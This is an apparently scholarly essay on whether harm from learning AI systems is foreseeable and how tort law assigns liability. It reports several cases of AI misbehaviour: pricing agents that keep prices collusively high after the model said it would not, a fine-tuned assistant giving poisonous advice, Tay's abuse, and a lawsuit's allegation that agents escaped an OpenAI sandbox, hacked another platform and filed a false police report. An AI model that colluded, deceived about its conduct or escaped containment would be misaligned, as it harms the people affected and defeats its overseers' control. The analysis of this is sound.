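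Companies can hire people to attack a system before its release. A few testers who think like trolls will find more flaws than thousands of friendly volunteers, and most attacks are variations on old ones. Defences also make attacks harder. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program that placed false orders, as Sarao did, learned to evade better and better detectors, but its orders became less effective as it did so.

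Hostile testing therefore weakens this argument considerably, especially for crude attacks. But the testers are a small team with a deadline, while the public has no time limit. A company can reasonably say that it did not foresee a particular trick, though it should have expected people to try some.

### Models that nobody can fully read

Developers might find a model's behaviour easier to anticipate if they could look inside it and see what it was inclined to do. They can do this with a simple junk mail filter, because each word has one number. A large language model has billions of parameters, and developers can't yet tell from them what it is inclined to do. Fish and colleagues describe the "intentions" of language models as largely uninterpretable, even to the people who build them. Keppo and colleagues write that companies using such models understand their workings no better than researchers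 do.

Asking a model how it will behave is not a reliable way to predict what it will do. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. An honest merchant who trusted that answer might then hand pricing over to an agent that keeps prices high.

The effect of an instruction is also hard to guess from its wording. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should compete harder, because a later price war worries them less. But when Fish and colleagues told some agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the agents' written plans mentioned price wars more often. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that played it down, made the agents consider it more.

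Researchers can still see some of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that predicted broad misbehaviour after bad fine-tuning. Researchers can also learn a lot about a model by experimenting on it from outside. Fish and colleagues rewound their sessions to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices. Nobody can run this experiment on a human manager. Keppo and colleagues note that regulators can't read executives' minds either, and regulators judge collusion by conduct.

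These methods work best when researchers already know what they are looking for. OpenAI's team searched for its pattern after others had discovered the misbehaviour. A developer can search a new model for known problems but can't yet rule out others. Perfect transparency would not have prevented every surprise either, since each of the two booksellers used a rule that fits on one line.

### Predicting an instance and predicting a kind

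These arguments are much better at explaining why nobody predicted a particular event than why nobody expected anything like it. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year, but knows that some will and sets its prices accordingly. Similarly, van der Goot could not have known what his bot would post on a given day, but could have expected it to post a threat sooner or later.

Even the 3/n bound is a prediction about a kind of failure, because a tester must define failure before counting it, and the resulting rate covers everything that fits the definition. It gives no information about failures the tester did not count, such as flattery in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. The definition must also be narrow enough to suggest a precaution, as "the bot may post a threat" suggests a word filter.

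Sometimes a behaviour is hard to anticipate because it is of a new kind, as emergent misalignment was in early 2025, but that is no longer an excuse once someone publishes the result. Economists had shown by 2020 that simpler pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without being instructed to, so a company that uses a language model to set prices today can't call collusion an unknown danger.

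### Why past surprises look obvious

It is much easier to name the right kind of behaviour to look for after the event. This is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who does so, because hindsight bias leads people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was.

The classic evidence comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes a well-known version of the experiment, in which students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. There were four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups each learned that a different outcome had happened, while a fifth learned nothing about the result. All five groups then estimated how likely they would have thought each outcome beforehand.

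Fischhoff found that people gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they had been told about, even if it was unlikely or the report was false. They also changed their minds about which facts in the story were relevant, and were largely unaware that the reported outcome had influenced them. Fischhoff called this tendency to see past events as inevitable "creeping determinism" (PSNet, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2005).

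Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a public record of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants. One of the failures was a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), reported in *Hindsight Bias*, which concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the average effect as 0.40 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average person who knows the result above about 66% of those who don't. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it may be smaller and less reliable than its fame suggests.

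Inspectors can judge the same plant very differently after an accident. *Accidents, Normal* describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe. It had an accident shortly afterwards, and the inspectors returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. The entry also criticises investigators who blame an accident on two suspicious conditions found at the scene without checking how many other plants have the same conditions and no accident.

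Hindsight bias also affects what people expect. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see few surprises in the past may often be surprised in the future, because they underestimate how much they still have to learn.

A useful safeguard against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote or did before the event, as Betley and colleagues did with their advance ratings. Microsoft does badly by this standard, because published warnings about learning software and Garvan's racist bot both came before Tay. The case against Waddell & Reed is weaker. The firm's earlier, slower sale shows that it knew a more cautious method, but the explanation of how its 9% rule could react to volume created by its own selling comes from people who already knew about the crash.

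## Foreseeability as a limit on liability

Judges in accident cases have to decide what a defendant should have expected when they already know what happened. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, wrote that "After the event even a fool is wise" in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The case's foreseeability rule still limits negligence claims in England and many other countries, and Calo's worry about emergent behaviour concerns the American version of that limit.

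### Duty and proximate cause

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. Foreseeability plays "a double role" here, a phrase the Privy Council quotes from Lord Russell. First, people owe a duty only to those whom their carelessness could foreseeably injure. Second, if they breach that duty, the rule of proximate cause ("remoteness" in English law) limits which consequences they must pay for, and this usually depends on what they could have foreseen.

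Suppose a restaurant owner leaves a wet floor unmarked and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The owner owed customers a duty of care and will have to pay for the injury. If a loose light fitting then falls on the customer in the hospital waiting room, the owner probably won't have to pay for that, even though the customer would have been at home if not for the fall.

In the 2015 article on robots, Calo points out that courts also consider foreseeability when they decide whether someone was careless, whether an employer is liable for an employee's actions, and whether a victim accepted a risk. Changing the concept would therefore affect much more of the law than proximate cause.

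### Burning oil and an exploding lamp

On 30 October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where a ship-repair company was welding. The works manager stopped the welding, made enquiries, decided that furnace oil would not catch fire in the open, and let the work resume. Two days after the spill, molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil. The oil ignited and the wharf burned. After hearing evidence from a distinguished scientist, the trial judge found that the company operating the ship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

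Under an English rule from 1921, the company would have had to pay anyway. In *Polemis*, the case that established the rule, dock workers let a board fall into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected the spark, but the court made the defendants pay for every direct consequence of their carelessness.

The Privy Council rejected that rule. It held that a careless defendant is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The oil had also fouled the repair company's slipways, which was foreseeable but trivial, and the judges thought it unjust for a trivial foreseeable loss to make someone liable for an unforeseeable disaster. This reasoning works only if fire and fouling are different kinds of damage, and the judges gave no method for sorting damage into kinds. If they had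 described the harm as "spilled oil damages a wharf", the wharf's owner would have won.

The owners of ships at the wharf sued over the same fire and won. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966, the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. The judges held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk when avoiding it costs nothing. In the first case, the wharf's owner had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. Its own workers had been welding above the oil, so the argument would have shown that it was careless too, which at that time would have defeated its claim. The two cases therefore reached opposite findings on whether the fire was foreseeable, partly because of what the parties chose to prove.

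Two years after the first *Wagon Mound* judgment, British judges considered a case about an accident that nobody could have predicted in detail. On 8 November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp to explore. The younger boy knocked it into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. A flame shot up about 30 feet, and he fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because the experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion.

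The boy won his final appeal, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in the House of Lords. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a comment in the Sydney Law Review, the Post Office's lawyer accepted that minor burns might have been foreseeable but argued that a 30-foot flame was different in kind. The judges disagreed. They held that anyone could foresee that a boy playing with a lamp might burn himself, and that it did not matter that the burns were worse than expected or happened in a strange way. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that "behaved in an unpredictable way".

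Lord Reid also recognised that a careless defendant can escape liability by showing that something new and unexpected intervened. For example, if a ceiling collapses and knocks over a tea urn, the collapse is the cause of the scalding, even if somebody had carelessly let children stand too close to the urn. But this exception would be hard to use for a car whose own software starts the engine, because the manufacturer supplied the software.

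### Calo's argument

Calo's argument about emergent behaviour has five steps, some of which the 2018 column leaves unstated:

1. Defendants have to pay only for categories of harm that they could foresee, even under strict liability.
2. Adaptive systems will sometimes cause harm outside any foreseeable category.
3. The victims of such harm will have no other way to get compensation.
4. Unless courts change the rule, some victims will therefore go without redress.
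5. Leaving them without redress would be worse than relaxing the rule, so courts should re-examine it.

The example of a hybrid car that learns to run its engine overnight in a garage, killing the household, is meant to make the second premise believable. The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but the first premise needs qualifying and the car is a poor example of the second.

### What the mink case decided

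Calo supports the first premise with a case from Washington state in which blasting frightened mink into killing their young. According to the column, the defendant was a demolition company and escaped liability because the harm was unforeseeable. The Washington Supreme Court's judgment in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954) differs from this account.

In May 1951 the defendant, a logging company, was blasting to build a road about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. Mink mothers are very excitable in the weeks after giving birth, and a sudden disturbance can lead them to kill their kittens. Foster's mink had grown used to the trains and traffic near the ranch, but not to explosions twice a day. By the time the ranch manager complained, they had killed an estimated 35 or 40 kittens. The company cut its usual charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14 but kept blasting,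 because a pause would have disrupted its logging for the season.

Foster sued only for the kittens that died after the complaint, and the trial court awarded $1,953.68. The company had foreseen these deaths, because it already knew what its blasting was doing. Legislators had anticipated a similar harm, since a state law required people to give notice before blasting within 1,500 feet of a fur farm at certain times of year.

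The Supreme Court reversed the award anyway. It reasoned that strict liability for blasting covers only the dangers that make blasting exceptionally hazardous, such as flying debris and violent vibrations. The noise that reached the ranch was mild, and the judges attributed the loss to the nervousness of mink. They did not decide whether Foster might have won on some other ground.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, adopted a general version of this approach in its third Restatement of tort law. Under its "risk standard", defendants are liable only for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, and a broken toe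 is not part of that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it. The same standard applies to strict liability, where the relevant risks are the ones that led courts or legislators to impose strict liability for the activity.

For an injured person, this is in one way worse than Calo suggests, because Foster lost even though the company knew about the harm. It is better in another way, because a court could award compensation for an unexpected harm without changing the doctrine if legislators made the sellers of adaptive software strictly liable on the ground that such software can do harm nobody expects. The unexpected harm would then be the kind of risk that justified the rule. But such a rule would have almost no limit, and the judges in *Foster* quoted the scholar William Prosser's objection to making a business pay for "every extreme of harm that it may cause".

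Whether the first premise holds also depends on the country. The Privy Council expressly left strict liability out of its ruling in *The Wagon Mound*. The House of Lords settled the point for England in *Cambridge Water* (1993), deciding that a tannery did not have to pay for polluting a water supply because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the chemical was spilling. In France, by contrast, a person in charge of an object generally has to pay for the harm it does, foreseeable or not, unless an overwhelming outside event caused it.

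Even in America, the textbook definition of strict liability leaves out foreseeability. CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*, from a law school casebook, lists only action, causation and harm as what the victim must prove. Foreseeability usually limits liability through the causation requirement or through the choice of which activities are subject to strict liability. So Calo is roughly right about American courts, but more precisely, the harm must be of the kind that made the activity dangerous.

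### How to describe the garage

The designers in Calo's story say that they never imagined their car killing anyone with carbon monoxide. That may be true if the harm is described as "carbon monoxide poisoning by a self-optimising car", but it is not believable if the harm is "a car's exhaust kills people in a closed garage", a danger people have recognised for about as long as cars have existed. In May 2018, the month the column appeared, The New York Times reported that more than two dozen people in the United States had died since 2006 after someone left a car with keyless ignition running in a garage. Those drivers had forgotten to turn the engine off, whereas Calo's car turns it on, but the exhaust kills in the same way.

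*Hughes* supports the broader description. Exhaust, like a paraffin lamp, is a known source of danger, and the software's reason for running the engine is part of how the accident happened, not what kind of accident it was. The family would still have to prove that the designers were careless, as the Post Office workmen clearly were when they left a manhole unattended. The family's lawyer would probably argue that the designers should not have let software start a petrol engine without checking where the car was or whether anybody was in it.

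American judges sometimes judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that a rule to prevent the engine from starting in an empty car costs $2 a car, and that the death of a family counts as a loss of $40 million. Suppose also that there are 10,000 ways the software might run the engine in a closed garage, such as to charge the battery overnight, and that each has a one in ten billion chance of killing a family during the car's life.

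For that route alone, *P* × *L* is $0.004, so no reasonable designer would spend $2 to prevent it. For all 10,000 routes together, the chance is about one in a million and *P* × *L* is $40. The $2 rule blocks every route, so it is worth adding, but a designer who considered the routes one by one would find no reason to add it.

This suggests describing the harm broadly enough to include everything that one reasonable precaution would prevent. "The car starts its engine in a garage to save fuel" is too narrow, because it leaves out most of the harm the precaution would prevent, while "the car hurts somebody" is too broad, because no single precaution would prevent all such harm. One weakness of this test is that a precaution can seem obvious only in hindsight, so the victim should have to show that a careful designer would have thought of it before the accident. No court has adopted the test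 as a formal rule, though it fits *Hughes*, where a watchman could have prevented burns of every kind.

The garage is therefore a weak example of the second premise. A better one would be a company that fine-tuned a coding assistant in early 2025 on carelessly collected programs, many with security holes. A user tells the assistant they are bored, follows its suggestion about medicines, and is poisoned. Training on insecure code was careless because it might let a stranger break into a customer's database. Poisoning is outside that risk, and nobody at the time had reason to regard insecure code as a source of medical danger. Researchers whom Betley and colleagues asked in advance to judge such a result found it highly surprising.

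The user's lawyer could reply that everyone knew chatbots sometimes gave dangerous medical advice, and that a careful company would have tested for it after any retraining. That is a decent argument, but it is much less clear that a company selling a programming tool should have run such tests than that a car designer should know about exhaust. The second premise is probably true for a few cases like this one, at least until someone publishes the effect.

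### The three incidents under two descriptions

None of Calo's three real incidents seems to have produced a court ruling on foreseeable harm, but each had possible claimants. The organisers of the Amsterdam event might have cancelled it and lost money. The chatbot Tay insulted the games developer Zoe Quinn by name. An investor whose stop-loss order sold a $40 share for $20 in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 did not get the share back. In each case, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how a judge describes it.

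| Incident | Narrow description: not foreseeable | Broad description: foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| The Amsterdam bot | Fragments of old tweets combine into a threat against one particular event | A bot that recombines thousands of tweets eventually posts a threat |
| Tay | Tay calls a particular games developer a whore | A new chatbot on Twitter posts abuse about people |
| The flash crash | A program speeds up in response to volume that its own sales help to create, just as market makers withdraw | A huge, fast sale with no price limit drives prices down, and other investors lose money |

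A broad description of the harm seems right for the Twitter bot and Tay. A word filter would have stopped many of the bot's possible threats, and hostile testing would have exposed many ways of getting abuse out of Tay. Neither precaution required predicting a particular sentence, and a careful operator could have thought of both in advance.

The flash crash is a harder case. A price limit would have restrained Waddell & Reed's program whatever caused the fall, which favours the broad description. But the program sold index futures, and the investor lost money on an individual share after its ordinary buyers had disappeared. Waddell & Reed could argue that a share selling for half its value is a different kind of loss from a market-wide fall of a few per cent. The investor would answer that both are losses from falling prices and differ only in size, which is no defence under *Hughes*. A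 judge could reasonably accept either argument.

The investor, the event's organisers and Quinn could each have lost a negligence claim even if the harm was entirely foreseeable, for reasons that would apply equally to a human trader or a human troll. American courts have long restricted negligence claims for purely financial losses, and Balkin notes that judges adapted this restriction to digital technology in the internet's early days. Balkin also points out that instability in the securities markets can be catastrophic even if nobody is physically hurt. Courts are cautious, too, about claims for fright or offence without physical injury.

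### Foreseeable to whom

The harm also has to be described in terms of what the particular defendant could foresee. Balkin argues that anyone who introduces a new technology can foresee that it will injure someone at some point, but that the people who could be sued may not all be able to foresee how and when. They may include the owner, the operator, the retailer, the programmers and the designers of the hardware and operating system.

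Foreseeing how an injury will happen matters less than Balkin suggests, because *Hughes* does not require it, and few courts would expect a defendant to foresee when. But foreseeing only "some injury, at some point" does not satisfy *The Wagon Mound*, which requires the kind of damage to be foreseeable. Balkin's point about the number of possible defendants is stronger. The company that wrote the hybrid car's fuel software knows that the software can start the engine, but the supplier of the operating system may not even know that the car has a petrol engine. If a dozen companies each contributed something harmless, the accident may have been foreseeable to somebody who knew how the whole car worked, but not to any one of the companies.

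Curtis Karnow, a lawyer who later became a judge in California, had raised this problem in 1996 in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*. Karnow expected that programs from many sources would interact so closely that courts could no longer pick out a responsible cause, and proposed insurance that would pay without anyone having to find one. In a later essay, Karnow argued that neither negligence nor strict liability was likely to reach the people who sell or use truly autonomous robots, because both depend on foreseeability. This is close to Calo's position, but Karnow limited it to machines that work out their own methods in ways their makers can't predict, and did not think the robots of the time qualified. Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends on how generally it is described, which is a problem for this argument too, because a robot can invent a new method of doing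 a familiar kind of damage.

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst examines the problem of foreseeability for the users of AI systems rather than their makers. Many of these systems advise a doctor, a driver or a financial adviser instead of acting alone, and Selbst argues that these users have difficulty predicting or correcting the systems' errors. For example, if a program that reads scans misses one tumour in a hundred, a doctor who uses it can foresee that it will miss some tumours but cannot tell which patients are affected. Following the program's advice for any one patient may look reasonable, even though the doctor knows that someone will be harmed. Checking every scan by hand would solve the problem but remove most of the reason for using the program.

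Selbst's argument holds up better than Calo's when the harm is described broadly, because Selbst accepts that the kind of harm is foreseeable. But that foresight is of little use to the person making the decision. It is more useful to the hospital, which can compare the program's error rate with its doctors' before buying it, so it may often be fairer to ask whether the hospital was careless in choosing the program.

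### Who is left without redress

The third premise, that victims have no other way to get compensation, is too strong. Even in *Foster*, the judges mentioned trespass, negligence and breach of the law on blasting near fur farms as possible grounds for a claim. Product liability laws and insurance can also help some victims. A defendant can usually call a harm unforeseeable only once, because the first accident puts everyone on notice. After a hybrid car kills a family in a garage, for example, its manufacturer can no longer call such deaths unforeseeable.

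This leaves fewer people without compensation than Calo's argument suggests: those who suffer a new kind of harm before anyone knows about it, and those whose injury no single defendant could have foreseen. Their losses may still be severe, and the first victims of a new harm remain uncompensated even though later victims will win their cases.

Whether the law should change is a question of fairness. The *Wagon Mound* judges thought it "too harsh a rule" to hold people responsible for more than the probable consequences of their acts, and gave the example of someone facing ruin over a slight mistake. Their argument seems less persuasive when the defendant is a large company that profits from releasing software it can't fully predict. Balkin worries, however, that liability without fault may stifle a developing technology. In the 2015 article, Calo suggests relying more on methods from environmental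 and financial regulation, which are meant to keep risk tolerable without waiting for a court to decide what someone should have foreseen.

### A lawsuit built on warnings

Calo imagined defendants who would swear that they had not foreseen the harm, but on 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued AI companies whose leaders had been predicting disaster for years. The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, want a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition and argue that the companies put people's health at risk and disrupt their use of their own property, including computers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,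 Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include releasing systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November.

Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

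Statements like these are good evidence that the companies knew their products might be dangerous. A chief executive who has publicly given a one in four chance of a very bad outcome would have difficulty arguing in court that serious harm was unimaginable. The plaintiffs also call the systems "black boxes" that the companies do not fully understand. This is consistent with the claim that harm was foreseeable, because a person can know that a machine is likely to hurt someone without knowing how.

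But the warnings are too broad to settle whether a particular injury was foreseeable. A warning about "the end of the world" does not help anyone choose a precaution, except perhaps to stop, which is what the plaintiffs want. Amodei's estimate covers many possible outcomes, so a family poisoned in a garage could not rely on it to show that their injury was foreseeable. One company's prediction also does not prove what another company knew, although a widely reported warning may affect what any reasonable developer should have considered. Altman made his remark before he ran OpenAI. The securities filing is more formal, but companies have a strong incentive to list every conceivable risk for investors, so listing a risk does not necessarily mean that anyone thought it was likely.

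A warning also cannot prove carelessness. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, ignoring a small risk was unreasonable because avoiding it would have cost nothing. Ending the development of new models would cost these companies an enormous amount, so a court using Hand's formula would need evidence about the size of the risk and about cheaper precautions. The suit may not test Calo's argument directly, because the plaintiffs seek an order about future conduct rather than compensation for a past injury.

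Treating a company's public warnings as proof of guilt would also give companies a reason to stop warning people. The usual legal test reduces this danger by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a company gains less by staying silent. But a judge who gave heavy weight to public warnings and overlooked a quieter competitor would still be rewarding silence.

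Past incidents are better evidence of foreseeability than predictions. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs say that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. If an escaped agent later damages someone's computers, the owner can point to a known danger of the same kind, as a second family could after the first death in a garage.

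Foreseeability would still depend on how broadly the harm is described. The complaint also mentions an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, which is a different kind of harm from a break-in. If the foreseeable harm is "an agent hacks a computer", someone whom the police wrongly question because of such a report could not use the July incident to show that the harm was foreseeable. If it is "an agent contacts outsiders without permission", both incidents fit the description, and limiting which outside systems an agent can reach would help to prevent both.

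## Who answers when no one foresaw the harm

Blaming the people who built and ran a learning machine may seem unfair if they could not have foreseen what it did, and blaming the machine seems pointless. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that nobody would therefore be responsible for a growing number of accidents. In one of its examples, which resembles Calo's garage, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, and runs into a small child while galloping round a flat.

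The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them.
2. Nobody who makes or operates a machine that keeps learning can predict or control its particular actions.
3. The machine can't bear responsibility either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

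According to Matthias, the manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control from the manufacturer. The owner is responsible if a candle burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody could write such a manual for lifts that keep adjusting to the traffic in an office building and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Matthias mostly assumes that a machine that keeps adjusting can't itself be responsible, and thinks people will not give such machines up.

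Somebody still chose to release the machine. The manufacturer could not control when the dog galloped, but had complete control over whether to sell a dog that might learn to. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it seems to be the main one. He also dismisses, in another footnote, statistics about how often such machines fail, because they can't guarantee that a particular machine won't. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, as when someone fires a rifle into a wood for fun with no idea whether anyone is walking there.

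This reply does not close the gap completely, because releasing an unpredictable system is sometimes the right thing to do. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. If it tells a healthy patient that they have cancer, nobody may have behaved badly, but somebody might still owe the patient money. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, whereas the law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them.

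### Negligence and what a test would have found

Negligence law protects people least against rare failures, because a claimant who sues over poor testing must show that a careful company would have tested more and that the extra tests would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong in the way that hurt the claimant, and a careful company would have run 3,000 test conversations. Those tests would have had about a 26% chance of exposing the fault, and it would take about 7,000 to pass 50%. Civil courts ask what is more likely than not, so on these figures the claimant would lose even if the company had run no tests.

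A claimant could easily argue that testing would have exposed the problem with Tay's repeat command, because one hostile tester would have found it quickly. The Amsterdam bot would also have failed a reasonable test, since a large batch of trial sentences would almost certainly have included a threat. Waddell & Reed is in a much better position, because its selling program would have passed tests on old market records. An investor would do better to complain about the program's missing price limit than about the testing.

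An American court has rejected the idea that releasing a fallible system is negligent in itself. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had generated, in response to a journalist, a false statement that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, in part because the host had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. Holding OpenAI liable just for operating ChatGPT, however careful it had been, would have amounted to strict liability, the judge reasoned. On this reasoning, the reply to Matthias that somebody chose to release the machine is not enough to establish negligence.

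### When the accident is the evidence

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man who was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel fell on him from an upper window. He could not say what the dealer's workers had done wrong, but the court ruled for him because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Traditionally, the claimant must show that such accidents rarely happen without negligence, that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, and that the claimant did not contribute to it.

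The rule's inference works only if carelessness makes the accident much more likely, which limits the rule even for software that nobody can explain, where it seems most useful. Suppose that one developer in five is careless. If careless developers' systems cause a type of accident ten times as often as careful developers' systems do, the odds that carelessness was behind such an accident are 1/4 × 10, or 2.5 to 1. If they cause it only three times as often, the odds are 0.75 to 1 and the claimant should lose. A strange accident is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness when careful developers' systems also often behave strangely.

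The need to show exclusive control is another obstacle. Van der Goot more or less had exclusive control of the Amsterdam bot, but a threat from a bot that shuffles words may show only that it had been running for a long time. Microsoft could argue that Tay's users helped write its posts. More than 15,000 accounts traded E-minis during the flash crash, and no firm controlled the market.

Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The Supreme Court of California required all of them to explain themselves. A judge could treat a chatbot's developer and operator the same way, since there are only two and they hold the records, but it would be unreasonable to ask thousands of traders to prove their innocence after a flash crash.

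### Software as a product in Europe

Under product liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. For a long time it was unclear whether software counted as a product, because legislators had written the rules with physical goods in mind.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes that doubt for products that reach the European market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer as a manufacturer. It applies to products supplied in the course of business, even free ones, so it would cover a chatbot like Tay but not a hobby program like the Amsterdam bot.

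A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court deciding this must consider whether the product can keep learning after release, as well as the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. According to the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, a company whose product can develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm that results. That description closely fits Calo's hybrid car. The manufacturer also could not argue that the defect arose after the sale, because that defence does not cover software the manufacturer still controls, for example by sending updates.

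The "development-risk defence" brings back unforeseeability in a narrower form. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer actually knew.

A company should find it much harder to prove that a defect was undiscoverable than to prove that a reasonable company would not have looked for it. One example is the coding assistant that a company fine-tuned on insecure code in early 2025, which gave a bored user dangerous advice about medicines. A careful company had little reason to test for that, but anyone who asked the assistant the right question a few dozen times would have seen the problem. Running a system can reveal behaviour that is emergent in the practical sense, so the defence that such a defect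 was undiscoverable should rarely succeed. A court might still decide that a defect is undiscoverable if nobody had reason to look for it, and no case will settle the point for some time.

The directive also helps claimants who can't see inside the software. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an easily understood form, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, which gives the claimant most of the benefit of *res ipsa loquitur* without having to show exclusive control. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company may rebut any of these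 presumptions.

The law's main weakness is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or private data. It would not have helped the victims of the flash crash, the clearest case of emergence on Calo's list. An investor who lost $20 on a share would get nothing. The organisers of the Amsterdam event would also get nothing if they were a business, because only individuals can claim. Zoe Quinn would need medical evidence that Tay's insult harmed her. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will likewise have to pay for harm to people even without fault, but not for money the agent loses. It reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

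Member states must bring national laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and must use the older rules. Those rules also continue to cover products already on the market, but a product substantially changed by an update or continued learning counts as new. National laws may differ on the development-risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the previous directive, and countries may keep such exceptions or add new ones for particular kinds of product.

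In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made evidence easier to obtain and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has taken a similar view (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the AI Act mainly lets regulators inspect and fine companies, and although fines may prevent further accidents, they do not compensate people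 already hurt.

### Software as a product in the United States

The United States has no comparable statute, so judges decide case by case whether software is a product. Even if it is, a claimant who challenges its design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. So although American product liability is called strict, it resembles negligence in design cases.

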